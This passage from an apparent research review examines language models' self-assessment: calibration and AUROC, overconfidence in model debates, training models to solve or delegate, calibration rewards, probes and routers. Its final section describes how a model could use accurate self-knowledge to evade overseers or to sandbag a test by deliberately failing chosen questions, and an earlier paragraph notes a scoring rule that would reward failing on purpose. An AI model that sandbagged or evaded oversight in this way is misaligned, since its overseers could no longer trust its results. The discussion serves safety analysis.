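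Choosing between tasks depends on discrimination, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures. Cash and colleagues measured this by asking people and models for their confidence in each answer. People and models did fairly well on the drawings, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.79, and poorly on the university questions, with 0.52 to 0.58. On general trivia, people scored 0.50, no better than chance, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.65.

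These figures pool all the answers from each group, which puts people at a disadvantage. A cautious person might give 60% to the answers they are surest of, while a bold person gives 80% to wild guesses. Each may rank their own answers sensibly, but the combined ranking looks poor. In the football study, people's AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.62 when the researchers calculated it for each person and averaged the results.

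The way of calculating AUROC largely determines who comes out ahead:

| Calculation | Models better | Equal | Models worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers pooled | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Each participant separately | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Cash and colleagues combine these 28 comparisons and suggest that models may have a slight advantage. But the separate calculation is more relevant to task selection, because an agent or a worker has to rank their own options. Models and people were about even on that measure.

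### Before and after the task

People's estimates of their own scores sometimes improve with experience. In the drawing game, their average error fell from 2.95 drawings before the task to 2.36 after it. ChatGPT-4's error was smaller than people's before the task, at 1.47 drawings, but rose to 3.67 afterward.

The evidence only partly supports Cash and colleagues' conclusion that people learn about their performance from doing a task, while models mostly don't. People's estimates didn't become more accurate on general trivia, where their final estimate of 44% was below the 50% they could expect from guessing. Their improvement on the university questions was only marginally significant. Claude 3.5 Haiku improved in both of the studies that included it.

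During the main rounds, none of the players learned which answers were right, so they had to judge from the experience of answering. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, where models received feedback after each coding contract, several became more selective.

Xu and colleagues found a related effect within a single model. They either had it answer ten questions and then estimate how many it got right, or had it estimate, without answering any, how many it could answer. The table shows the average calibration error (ECE) across nine combinations of subject and level.

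| Model | Estimate after answering | Estimate without answering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 25 points | 14 points |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 39 points | 14 points |
| GPT-4o | 18 points | 13 points |

(The study's own averages for Claude and GPT-4o appear to be swapped, so these come from the nine individual results.)

All three models assessed themselves better before producing any answers. Xu and colleagues suggest that answering and judging are different processes, and that doing both at once interferes with the judgement. Kaddour and colleagues similarly suggest that a plausible patch distracts an assessor from how hard the task was.

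Estimating without answering didn't help with every subject, though. On college biology, where Llama and Claude got about 90% of the questions right, their calibration errors rose from 5 and 8 points to 17. The method seems to lower confidence in general, which helps on hard questions and hurts on easy ones.

### Expecting to win

Agents that bid against each other or decide whether to delegate also need to judge themselves against others. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, tested this with public policy debates among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. After each of its three speeches, a model privately stated its chance of winning.

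A debate has one winner, so the two sides' chances of winning should add up to 100%. One model may have good reason to expect to win, but debaters' estimates of their own chances should average 50%. In 60 debates between different models, the average was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of these debates, both sides gave themselves at least a 75% chance of winning by the end.

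Part of the increase could come from when the models gave their estimates. Each model stated its chance of winning just after writing its own speech and before seeing its opponent's speech from the same round, so it had always seen one more speech from its own side than from the other. But the opponent was in the same position, and a good forecaster would have allowed for that.

Differences in ability don't explain the overconfidence, because it also appeared when models debated copies of themselves:

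| Debate | After the opening speech | After the closing speech |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Same model, told the opponent was equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Same model, told its chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

Models that were told the correct odds of winning began with an average confidence of exactly 50%. That average is partly a coincidence, because individual models ranged from 36% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for GPT-4o mini. Average confidence then rose by 7 points during the debate, although the two sides' chances of winning could not both have improved. The reminder did eliminate the most extreme cases, since none of those debates ended with both sides above 75%.

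Prasad and Nguyen cite an earlier study in which college debaters also expected to win, estimating their chances at 65% on average. The debaters' estimates had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, compared with about 8 for the models' opening estimates in debates between different models. As with trivia, people and models were similarly overconfident, but people's estimates varied much more.

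### Choosing how hard a task to attempt

After the puzzle test, Gill and Qiao's students chose between two typing tasks. Each task had a rule for which letter to type in response to letters on the screen, and the student had 60 seconds to type 20 letters without a mistake. The harder task had a more complex rule and paid more. Every student made this choice twice, with different pairs of tasks.

In the harder pair, the simple task paid $6.50 for success and the complex one $11, while failure at either paid $1. If p is the chance of success at the complex task and q the chance at the simple one, the average payoffs are

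complex: 11p + (1 − p) = 1 + 10p

simple: 6.5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 5.5q.

The complex task is the better choice when p, the chance of completing it, is more than 0.55 times q, the chance of completing the simple task. A student who was certain to complete the simple task should therefore have chosen the complex one if their chance of completing it was above 55%.

About 80% of students chose the task with the higher expected payoff. Nearly all the others chose the complex task when the simple one would have paid more on average. Across all students, the chosen task was worth 93% of the better one, which implies that those who chose wrongly gave up about a third of what they could have expected.

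Among students with the same puzzle score, those who overestimated their score by two points were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose the complex task than those who underestimated it by two points.

The 80% figure is less certain than it sounds. Each student attempted only the task they chose, so Gill and Qiao had to estimate how each would have done on the other. They did this only for the harder pair, because almost everyone who chose the simple task in the easier pair succeeded. Their estimates also used each student's actual result, so an unlucky failure could make a reasonable choice look like a mistake. Sixty-six students chose the complex task and failed, and the method classified about 59 students as having chosen wrongly. If these groups largely overlap, the study may overstate how often students overreached.

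Overconfidence also isn't the only possible reason for choosing a task that is too complex. The students estimated their scores on the puzzles but not their chances at the typing tasks, so the experiment has a version of the problem Manski described. Some may have enjoyed the challenge, just as people in the potion game leaned slightly toward hard potions that offered no extra reward.

The closest experiment with models is Barkan and colleagues' test with coding contracts, but it differs in ways that affect what each one can show:

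| | Students and typing tasks | Models and coding contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Simple or complex task | Accept or decline one job |
| Pay for harder work | Higher | The same |
| Estimate requested | Score on a different test | Chance of success on the same job |
| Result on the rejected option | Estimated statistically | Known from the way the researchers chose the problems |
| Common mistake | Choosing the complex task | Accepting too many jobs |

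In both cases, the common mistake was to attempt too much. But the error rates shouldn't be compared, because the researchers set the odds and payments, which largely determine how many mistakes are possible.

A fair comparison would offer models a menu like the students', but with coding problems, because most models would find typing tasks trivial. It could show whether overconfidence leads models to choose harder work that pays more. The contracts couldn't show this because they all paid a dollar.

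Kuruvila, Serra-Garcia and Song (2025), in *Choosing Challenge*, registered an experiment in which participants will choose between a basic task and one that is either longer or more difficult. They will receive their choice 75% of the time and the alternative 25% of the time, so the researchers can also observe how people do at tasks they rejected. The study will test whether access to an AI chatbot changes people's choices, but no models will choose tasks. The registration, last updated in November 2025, lists the study as in development, with an end date of December 31, 2026.

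People and models may also differ in when they stop working on a problem. Both take longer on harder problems, but Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reports opposite patterns on the same problem. Reasoning models write more when they get it wrong than when they get it right, while people tend to disengage. This doesn't show that models misjudge their chances of success, since persisting may have no downside for them.

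### Is a model's confidence a self-report?

When a person says "I'm 70% sure", listeners usually assume it describes that person's state of mind. A model could produce the same words by copying how people talk about similar questions, and the number would not have to depend on anything about the model.

People also rely on cues to judge how certain they are. Cash and colleagues describe three kinds: features of the task, features of the situation, and the experience of doing the task, such as how easily an answer came to mind. They argue that chatbots almost certainly have access to features of the task but almost certainly lack the experience of doing it. This difference could explain why people's estimates improved after the drawing game while ChatGPT's got worse.

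However, a model's confidence can depend on its own state even if it has no feelings. The probabilities it assigns to possible answers could affect its confidence much as ease of recall affects a person's. That would fit the slight advantage that Kadavath and colleagues' models had in predicting their own results, though knowledge of general difficulty could explain most of what looks like self-knowledge.

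Results from the drawing game support the same conclusion. ChatGPT and people were overconfident about the same words, with a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that both responded to similar features of the drawings. But on general trivia, ChatGPT's overconfidence was essentially unrelated to people's, so it can't have been copying their confidence question by question.

Role-play provides the clearest evidence against treating a model's confidence as a self-report. Xu and colleagues found that models gave higher confidence when told to answer as an expert and lower confidence when told to answer as a layman, while their accuracy stayed about the same. Confidence also varied with the race, gender and age of the person the model was playing, in line with common stereotypes. A change in tone is understandable when a model is asked to play someone else, but the confidence it gave no longer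 described what it could do.

Developers often begin an agent's instructions by calling it an expert programmer. If the effect carries over to agents, the label could lead them to accept more work without making them better at it.

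## Can agents be taught to choose tasks better?

Training can teach a language model to choose better between attempting a question and handing it to a stronger model, without making it worse at answering. The clearest evidence comes from exam-style questions and short programming tasks, so it's uncertain how well the improvement carries over to jobs that take an agent hours. The training design also affects how hard a task the agent will accept, and some ways of discouraging failure would make it decline hard work that is worth doing.

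An agent may choose tasks badly because its estimates are all too high or because they rank the tasks in the wrong order. Suppose an agent can complete 35% of the jobs on offer but gives each one a 70% chance of success. If it earns $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure, it accepts every job and loses an average of 30 cents per job. Anyone who knows its record can lower every estimate to 35%, and the agent will then decline every job and break even. To make money, it needs new information about the individual jobs, because shifting all the estimates together can't show which ones it can complete. If it accepted only those, it would earn an average of 35 cents per job offered.

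Several changes in earlier experiments mostly shifted models' estimates or choices overall. Models in the contract experiment earned more mainly by declining more contracts, and Kaddour and colleagues' bug-finding prompt lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates about equally for good and bad patches.

### Training a model to solve or delegate

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before answering a question, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger model. The models gave no probabilities, so their beliefs about their ability can only be inferred from their choices.

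Without training, models delegated too little. On 490 mathematics questions, every model from six families, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, chose to solve more questions than it answered correctly. The researchers then trained four Qwen3 models and two OLMo2 models with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat responses that earn a high reward. The method had four steps:

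1. The untrained model attempted each training question five times. A mathematics question counted as solvable if at least one answer was correct. A multiple-choice science question needed three correct answers, because a guess is more likely to succeed.
2. The model read each question 16 times, and each time wrote a short explanation and a decision to solve or delegate.
3. A decision that matched the results from step 1 earned 1 point, and any other decision lost 1 point. Training favored the responses that scored above the average for their group of 16.
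4. The trained model attempted the test questions five times each, and the researchers compared its decisions with these new results, in case training had changed what it could solve.

A model learns nothing from step 3 when all 16 of its decisions are the same, and the Qwen3 models initially chose to solve almost every question. The researchers therefore began with questions on which a model's decisions had varied. Without this warm-up, the 8-billion-parameter model still chose to solve 484 of the 490 test questions.

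The table gives each model's macro F1 score, which is the average of two scores, one for each decision, where 1 is perfect. The score for "delegate", for example, is high only if the model delegates most of the questions it can't answer correctly and these make up most of the questions it delegates. The last column compares the model's accuracy at answering questions with its accuracy before training.

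| Model | Mathematics, before and after | Science, before and after | Accuracy kept (mathematics / science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 → 0.80 | 0.46 → 0.67 | 99% / 102% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 → 0.80 | 0.42 → 0.64 | 101% / 102% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.77 | 0.45 → 0.62 | 101% / 102% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.51 → 0.75 | 0.45 → 0.57 | 101% / 100% |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.74 → 0.89 | 0.55 → 0.69 | 102% / 107% |
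| OLMo2-13B | 0.67 → 0.89 | 0.54 → 0.66 | 101% / 100% |

Accuracy could have stayed the same while the model gained some abilities and lost others. To check, the researchers counted how many questions went from solvable to unsolvable or the reverse. On average, 4.5% did, below the 5.4% expected from chance differences between two sets of five attempts.

Other training methods did more damage. Models trained to copy the correct decision directly, with no explanation, kept an average of only 34% of their accuracy in mathematics and 20% in science. This loss of accuracy could also make their decisions look better than they were, since a model that has lost an ability is right to delegate questions it could once have solved. Step 4 reports the loss separately to avoid this misreading.

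### Better ranking or just more delegation?

A model can delegate the right number of questions but choose the wrong ones. One version of Qwen3-4B, trained on explanations written by a larger model, chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics questions and could solve 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its decisions to solve or delegate were right, fewer than if it had attempted every question. With reinforcement learning, 87.8% of decisions were right.

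Much of the improvement came from recognising broad types of question. The mathematics test combined school word problems with two sets of harder competition problems. To see how much the type mattered, Yang and colleagues shuffled each model's decisions within each of the three sets, which kept the number of delegated questions in each set but broke the link to individual questions. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.80 to 0.70. Random decisions across the whole test would score about 0.47, so roughly 70% of the model's advantage over chance came from telling the sets apart. The rest came from telling apart questions within a set, which is the only part that would help an agent choose among similar bugs.

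Attempting a question can still give a model better information about its ability than reading the question does. In a simple alternative to training, the untrained model answers five times and delegates if its answers disagree too much. For Qwen3-4B, this scored 0.78 on mathematics, close to the trained model's score, and 0.75 on science, well above the trained model's 0.64. But it requires five full solutions, while the trained model decided after writing about 150 to 185 tokens.

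### Does the model know its own ability?

To test whether the models had learned about themselves or only about difficulty in general, Yang and colleagues used 722 Python problems, although the models had trained for this decision only on mathematics or science. They sampled 32 solutions per problem from each Qwen3 model and from OLMoE, a model from another laboratory, and used the share that passed the tests as a measure of each model's ability. (The training itself used only five attempts per question.)

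They then calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are related after allowing for a third. If d is the decision to solve, s is the model's own success rate and o is OLMoE's, the partial correlation between the decision and the model's own success is

(r_ds − r_do × r_so) / √((1 − r_do²)(1 − r_so²)),

where r_ds is the ordinary correlation between d and s, and so on. If the decisions followed only the kind of difficulty that OLMoE's results capture, this would be close to zero.

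| Model | Trained on | Decision and own success, allowing for OLMoE's | Decision and OLMoE's success, allowing for own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Mathematics | 0.256 | 0.093 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Science | 0.224 | 0.067 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 0.280 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3-4B | Science | 0.322 | 0.063 |

The decisions followed the model's own success more closely in every case. They also scored 0.05 to 0.06 higher than a rule that delegated the same number of problems, choosing the ones OLMoE solved least often, even though that rule used 32 tested solutions per problem.

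This is good evidence that the models learned more than which problems are hard for OLMoE, but weaker evidence of self-knowledge. Different Qwen3 models probably fail on many of the same problems, so a policy that learned what is hard for Qwen3 models in general would produce similar correlations. Comparing each model with a Qwen3 model of similar ability would be a stricter test. The researchers swapped decision policies between models, but the policies for the 4B and 8B models chose to solve almost the same share of questions (89.1% and 89.2%), so the swap provides little evidence about individual questions.

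### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Another approach is to reward a model for stating the right probability. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out that ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer. They had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model give an answer and its confidence, q, and set the reward as

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With 90% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

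p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

The average reward is highest when the model's stated chance of being right, q, equals its true chance, p. That average is then p², which rises with p, so the model also gains by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Not every scoring formula has both properties. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that accurately states its probability p of being right would get an average reward of p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is −0.19 at p = 0.5. The model would get 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong, stated with 0% confidence, so the reward would encourage it to fail on purpose.

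The researchers trained the model on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from more than one passage, and also tested it on six other sets of questions:

| Measure | Test | Reward for correct answers only | Reward for correct answers and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| | Six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error (ECE) | HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.03 |
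| | Six other sets | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | HotpotQA | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| | Six other sets | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The higher AUROC shows that the training did more than lower the model's confidence. Some of the gain on HotpotQA may have been easy to achieve, because the researchers removed one or both of the necessary passages from two thirds of the questions, and a missing passage is a strong clue that the answer will be wrong. But AUROC rose almost as much on the other sets. Calibration was less reliable there, with an average error of 21 percentage points.

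The model stated its confidence only after answering, so an agent choosing a job would need the same training with estimates made in advance.

### Feedback and internal probes

Feedback is easier to apply than training because it changes only the prompt. According to Barkan and colleagues, Fang, Zhao and Cheng's *Credence Calibration Game?* (2025) adds a summary of past successes and failures to the prompt to improve calibration. An agent can easily learn from such a summary that it fails too often, but the summary improves its ranking of tasks only if the agent can work out which kinds of task it fails.

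The contract experiment suggests that teaching agents to choose tasks better is difficult, since most models' AUROC improved only somewhat by the ninth contract and several smaller models' AUROC fell. But nine contracts are very few to learn from, and a longer record might help more.

A probe is a small classifier, trained on past results, that uses the internal activity a question produces in the model to predict whether the model will succeed. *No Answer Needed* (Cencerrado and colleagues, 2025) uses a probe. Yang and colleagues cite the paper as a sign that some information about correctness is present before the model writes an answer.

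Yang and colleagues also trained their own probes, in a smaller comparison on the two smallest Qwen3 models. On mathematics, the probes scored 0.70 and 0.71, while reinforcement learning scored 0.84 and 0.85. On science, the probes scored 0.55 and 0.56, and reinforcement learning scored 0.66 and 0.67. A probe can't reduce the model's accuracy because it leaves the model unchanged, but these probes evidently missed information that the trained models could use. Gaven and colleagues found something similar in their simulated zoo, where a small network on top of an unchanged model made poor predictions.

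### Reassessing when conditions change

An agent's estimate of its ability may become outdated during a task. Roboticists worked on this problem before language-model agents were common. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) describes a simulated robot that had to deliver cargo to one of three places while avoiding craters and dust. Before setting out, the robot simulated each journey and chose the destination with the highest chance of success. Along the way, it compared what it saw with what it had predicted, and reassessed its chances only if the difference was surprising.

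The researchers measured surprise by adding up the probabilities of every outcome less likely than the one the robot saw. Suppose the robot expected a 2% chance of seeing no craters, 8% of seeing one, 60% of two, 27% of three and 3% of four. If it saw three, the total would be 2% + 8% + 3% = 13%. If it saw four, the total would be 2%. The robot reassessed its chances when the total fell below 5%, so seeing four craters would make it reconsider its destination, but seeing three would not.

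When the obstacles stayed where they were, reassessing during the journey worked as well as a single assessment at the start. When they moved during the journey, the robot that reassessed made significantly more deliveries in 100 attempts. In a second test, its confidence also rose when obstacles disappeared, so it wasn't just growing more cautious.

The robot had a big advantage over a coding agent because its simulator was an exact copy of its world, apart from the obstacles it didn't know about. A coding agent has no such copy of a software project. It could still reassess after an unexpected test result, but this would help only if the new estimate was better than the old one. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment with software bugs, the agents made a new estimate after every tool call, and most did not become less overconfident.

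### How training affects the choice of difficulty

All these methods can change which tasks an agent attempts, even if nobody intends that. In Yang and colleagues' training, delegating a solvable question costs as much as attempting an unsolvable one, so a model can't play safe by delegating everything. It should choose to solve when the question is more likely than not to count as solvable. For mathematics, where one correct answer in five is enough, this means

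1 − (1 − p)⁵ > 0.5, or p > 0.13,

if the attempts are independent. For science, where three answers must be correct, it means p > 0.5. The training therefore encourages a model to attempt a mathematics problem that it would solve about one time in seven, but not a science question with the same odds.

A direct penalty for failure would be less balanced. Suppose an attempt earns 1 point for success and loses 4 for failure, while declining earns 0. Under the acceptance rule, the agent should decline any task with less than an 80% chance of success. That would be sensible if a failure did four times as much harm as a success did good. But if a failure wasted only an hour of computing, the agent would be declining many hard tasks that were worth trying. It might also stop improving. An agent with a 40% chance of success on some kind of task would lose an average of 2 points per attempt, so training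 would push it to decline such tasks, and it would then get no more practice at them.

If an agent chose its own questions, the calibration reward could also teach it to pick the easiest ones, because those earn the most. A well-calibrated model earns p² on average, where p is its chance of answering correctly. That is 0.81 on questions it gets right 90% of the time and 0.25 on questions it gets right half the time. Damani and colleagues chose the questions, so their model couldn't take advantage of this. The simulated robot could choose, and it was designed to pick the destination it was surest of reaching. A probe creates no such incentive until somebody decides how to use its predictions.

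In Yang and colleagues' tests on Python problems, training led the two models to delegate more problems they couldn't solve, but also some they could. Before training, the models chose to solve 98–100% of the hard problems, although they could solve only 8–17%. After training, they chose to solve 11–33%, and their ability was about the same. The researchers then had the models attempt the problems they had delegated, which included all difficulties, and 13–20% of the attempts succeeded. By that measure, out of 722 problems, each trained model delegated about 12 to 19 that it would have solved. This matters little if a stronger model takes over those problems, but if nobody does, they go unsolved.

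Decisions about which tasks to delegate can also help choose tasks for training, since an agent with a good sense of its limits might reasonably practice the tasks it would avoid at work. Yang and colleagues used trained models to select medical exam questions for further training. The selection favored questions the models would delegate, but left out the 20% that looked hardest for the original model and the 20% that looked easiest. With Qwen3-4B, training on the selected questions raised accuracy from 42% to 56–57%, compared with 48% after training on the full set of 50,000. With Qwen3-1.7B, the selected questions were hardly better than random ones.

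### Who should choose?

An agent that judges its own ability can decide which tasks to delegate. Yang and colleagues tested this on the 490 mathematics questions, letting models delegate to a much larger Qwen3 model. The trained 1.7B model delegated 96 questions and the 4B model 73.

| Who answers | Accuracy with Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy with Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| The small model answers everything | 60% | 69% |
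| It delegates the same number at random | 65% | 72% |
| It chooses what to delegate | 73% | 80% |
| The large model answers everything | 86% | 86% |

However, knowing its own ability isn't enough for an agent to delegate well. In a further experiment with science questions, Qwen3-1.7B failed on 49.1% of attempts, but delegating to a larger model could correct only 29.9 percentage points of those failures. Both models failed on the rest, so delegating those questions was a waste of money. If the small model's chance is p, the large model's is t and delegation costs k, the small model should delegate when

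t − p > k.

With k = 0.1, a question with p = 0.1 and t = 0.15 isn't worth delegating, even though the small model will probably get it wrong. But it is worth delegating a question with p = 0.6 and t = 0.95, which the small model would probably get right.

Yang and colleagues trained models with a reward based on this rule, and the models outperformed the other practical routing methods in the comparison. Training can therefore teach a model to take costs into account, but each model learned a single cost and would need retraining if that cost changed. At the higher costs, the models stopped delegating, partly because so many of their decisions were identical that there was nothing to compare during training.

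An outside router avoids some of these problems. It can keep records of every available model and apply a new price or penalty immediately. In Wang, Zhou and colleagues' exam experiment, scores improved when the researchers applied the acceptance rule to the models' stated confidence. But a router may have less information about the agent than the agent does. The rule based on OLMoE's results did worse than the agents' own decisions, and a router trained on one model can be badly wrong about another. When Yang and colleagues paired the 1.7B model with the policy trained for the 8B model, the resulting system chose to solve 89% of the mathematics questions but could solve only 78%.

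Damani and colleagues provide a closer comparison, because they also trained a separate classifier to judge a model's finished answers. The classifier ranked answers better than the model trained on the calibration reward did on mathematics (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67), but slightly worse on other subjects (0.55 against 0.60). A separate classifier may therefore be a good choice for familiar tasks but a poorer one when the tasks change.

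People can better judge whether a hard task is worth attempting for a small chance of success, because that depends on what the result is for. They can't review thousands of small decisions, but they could specify how much success and failure matter, let the router apply those values, and review the tasks the agent declines. Reviewing those tasks would be the most direct way to notice that an agent had become too cautious.

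These methods are harder to apply to long jobs. Yang and colleagues' method needs five attempts at every training task, which is cheap when the task is an exam question. Kirgis and colleagues' research agents each had a budget of $3,000 per question, so five attempts could cost up to $15,000 and would produce only one training example. An agent's designers would probably have to learn from jobs it had already done, which would be a biased sample if the agent had chosen them itself.

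### Risks of accurate self-knowledge

Better self-assessment would also help an agent that someone uses to cause harm. Barkan and colleagues point out that a failed attempt at something harmful can lead to detection, so an agent is more dangerous if it can predict its failures. The same applies to an agent that tries to evade its overseers on its own initiative, because it too has to judge which attempts would work.

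Self-knowledge would also make it easier for a model to sandbag, or deliberately score below its true ability on a test. Suppose a model tries to get exactly 50 of 100 questions right. It picks 50 that it predicts it can answer and deliberately fails the rest. If it is overconfident, it might answer only 35 of the 50 correctly and fall well short of its target. Barkan and colleagues expect that such errors would be large enough to detect in the models they tested. They conclude that poor self-knowledge currently limits several of these risks, but warn that calibration could improve rapidly.

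This is a reason to consider keeping some of the information outside the agent. A router can use a probe or a record of past results without showing the agent the resulting predictions, whereas Yang and colleagues' training puts the knowledge into the model. The separation wouldn't be complete, because the agent could gradually infer the router's predictions from the jobs it received.
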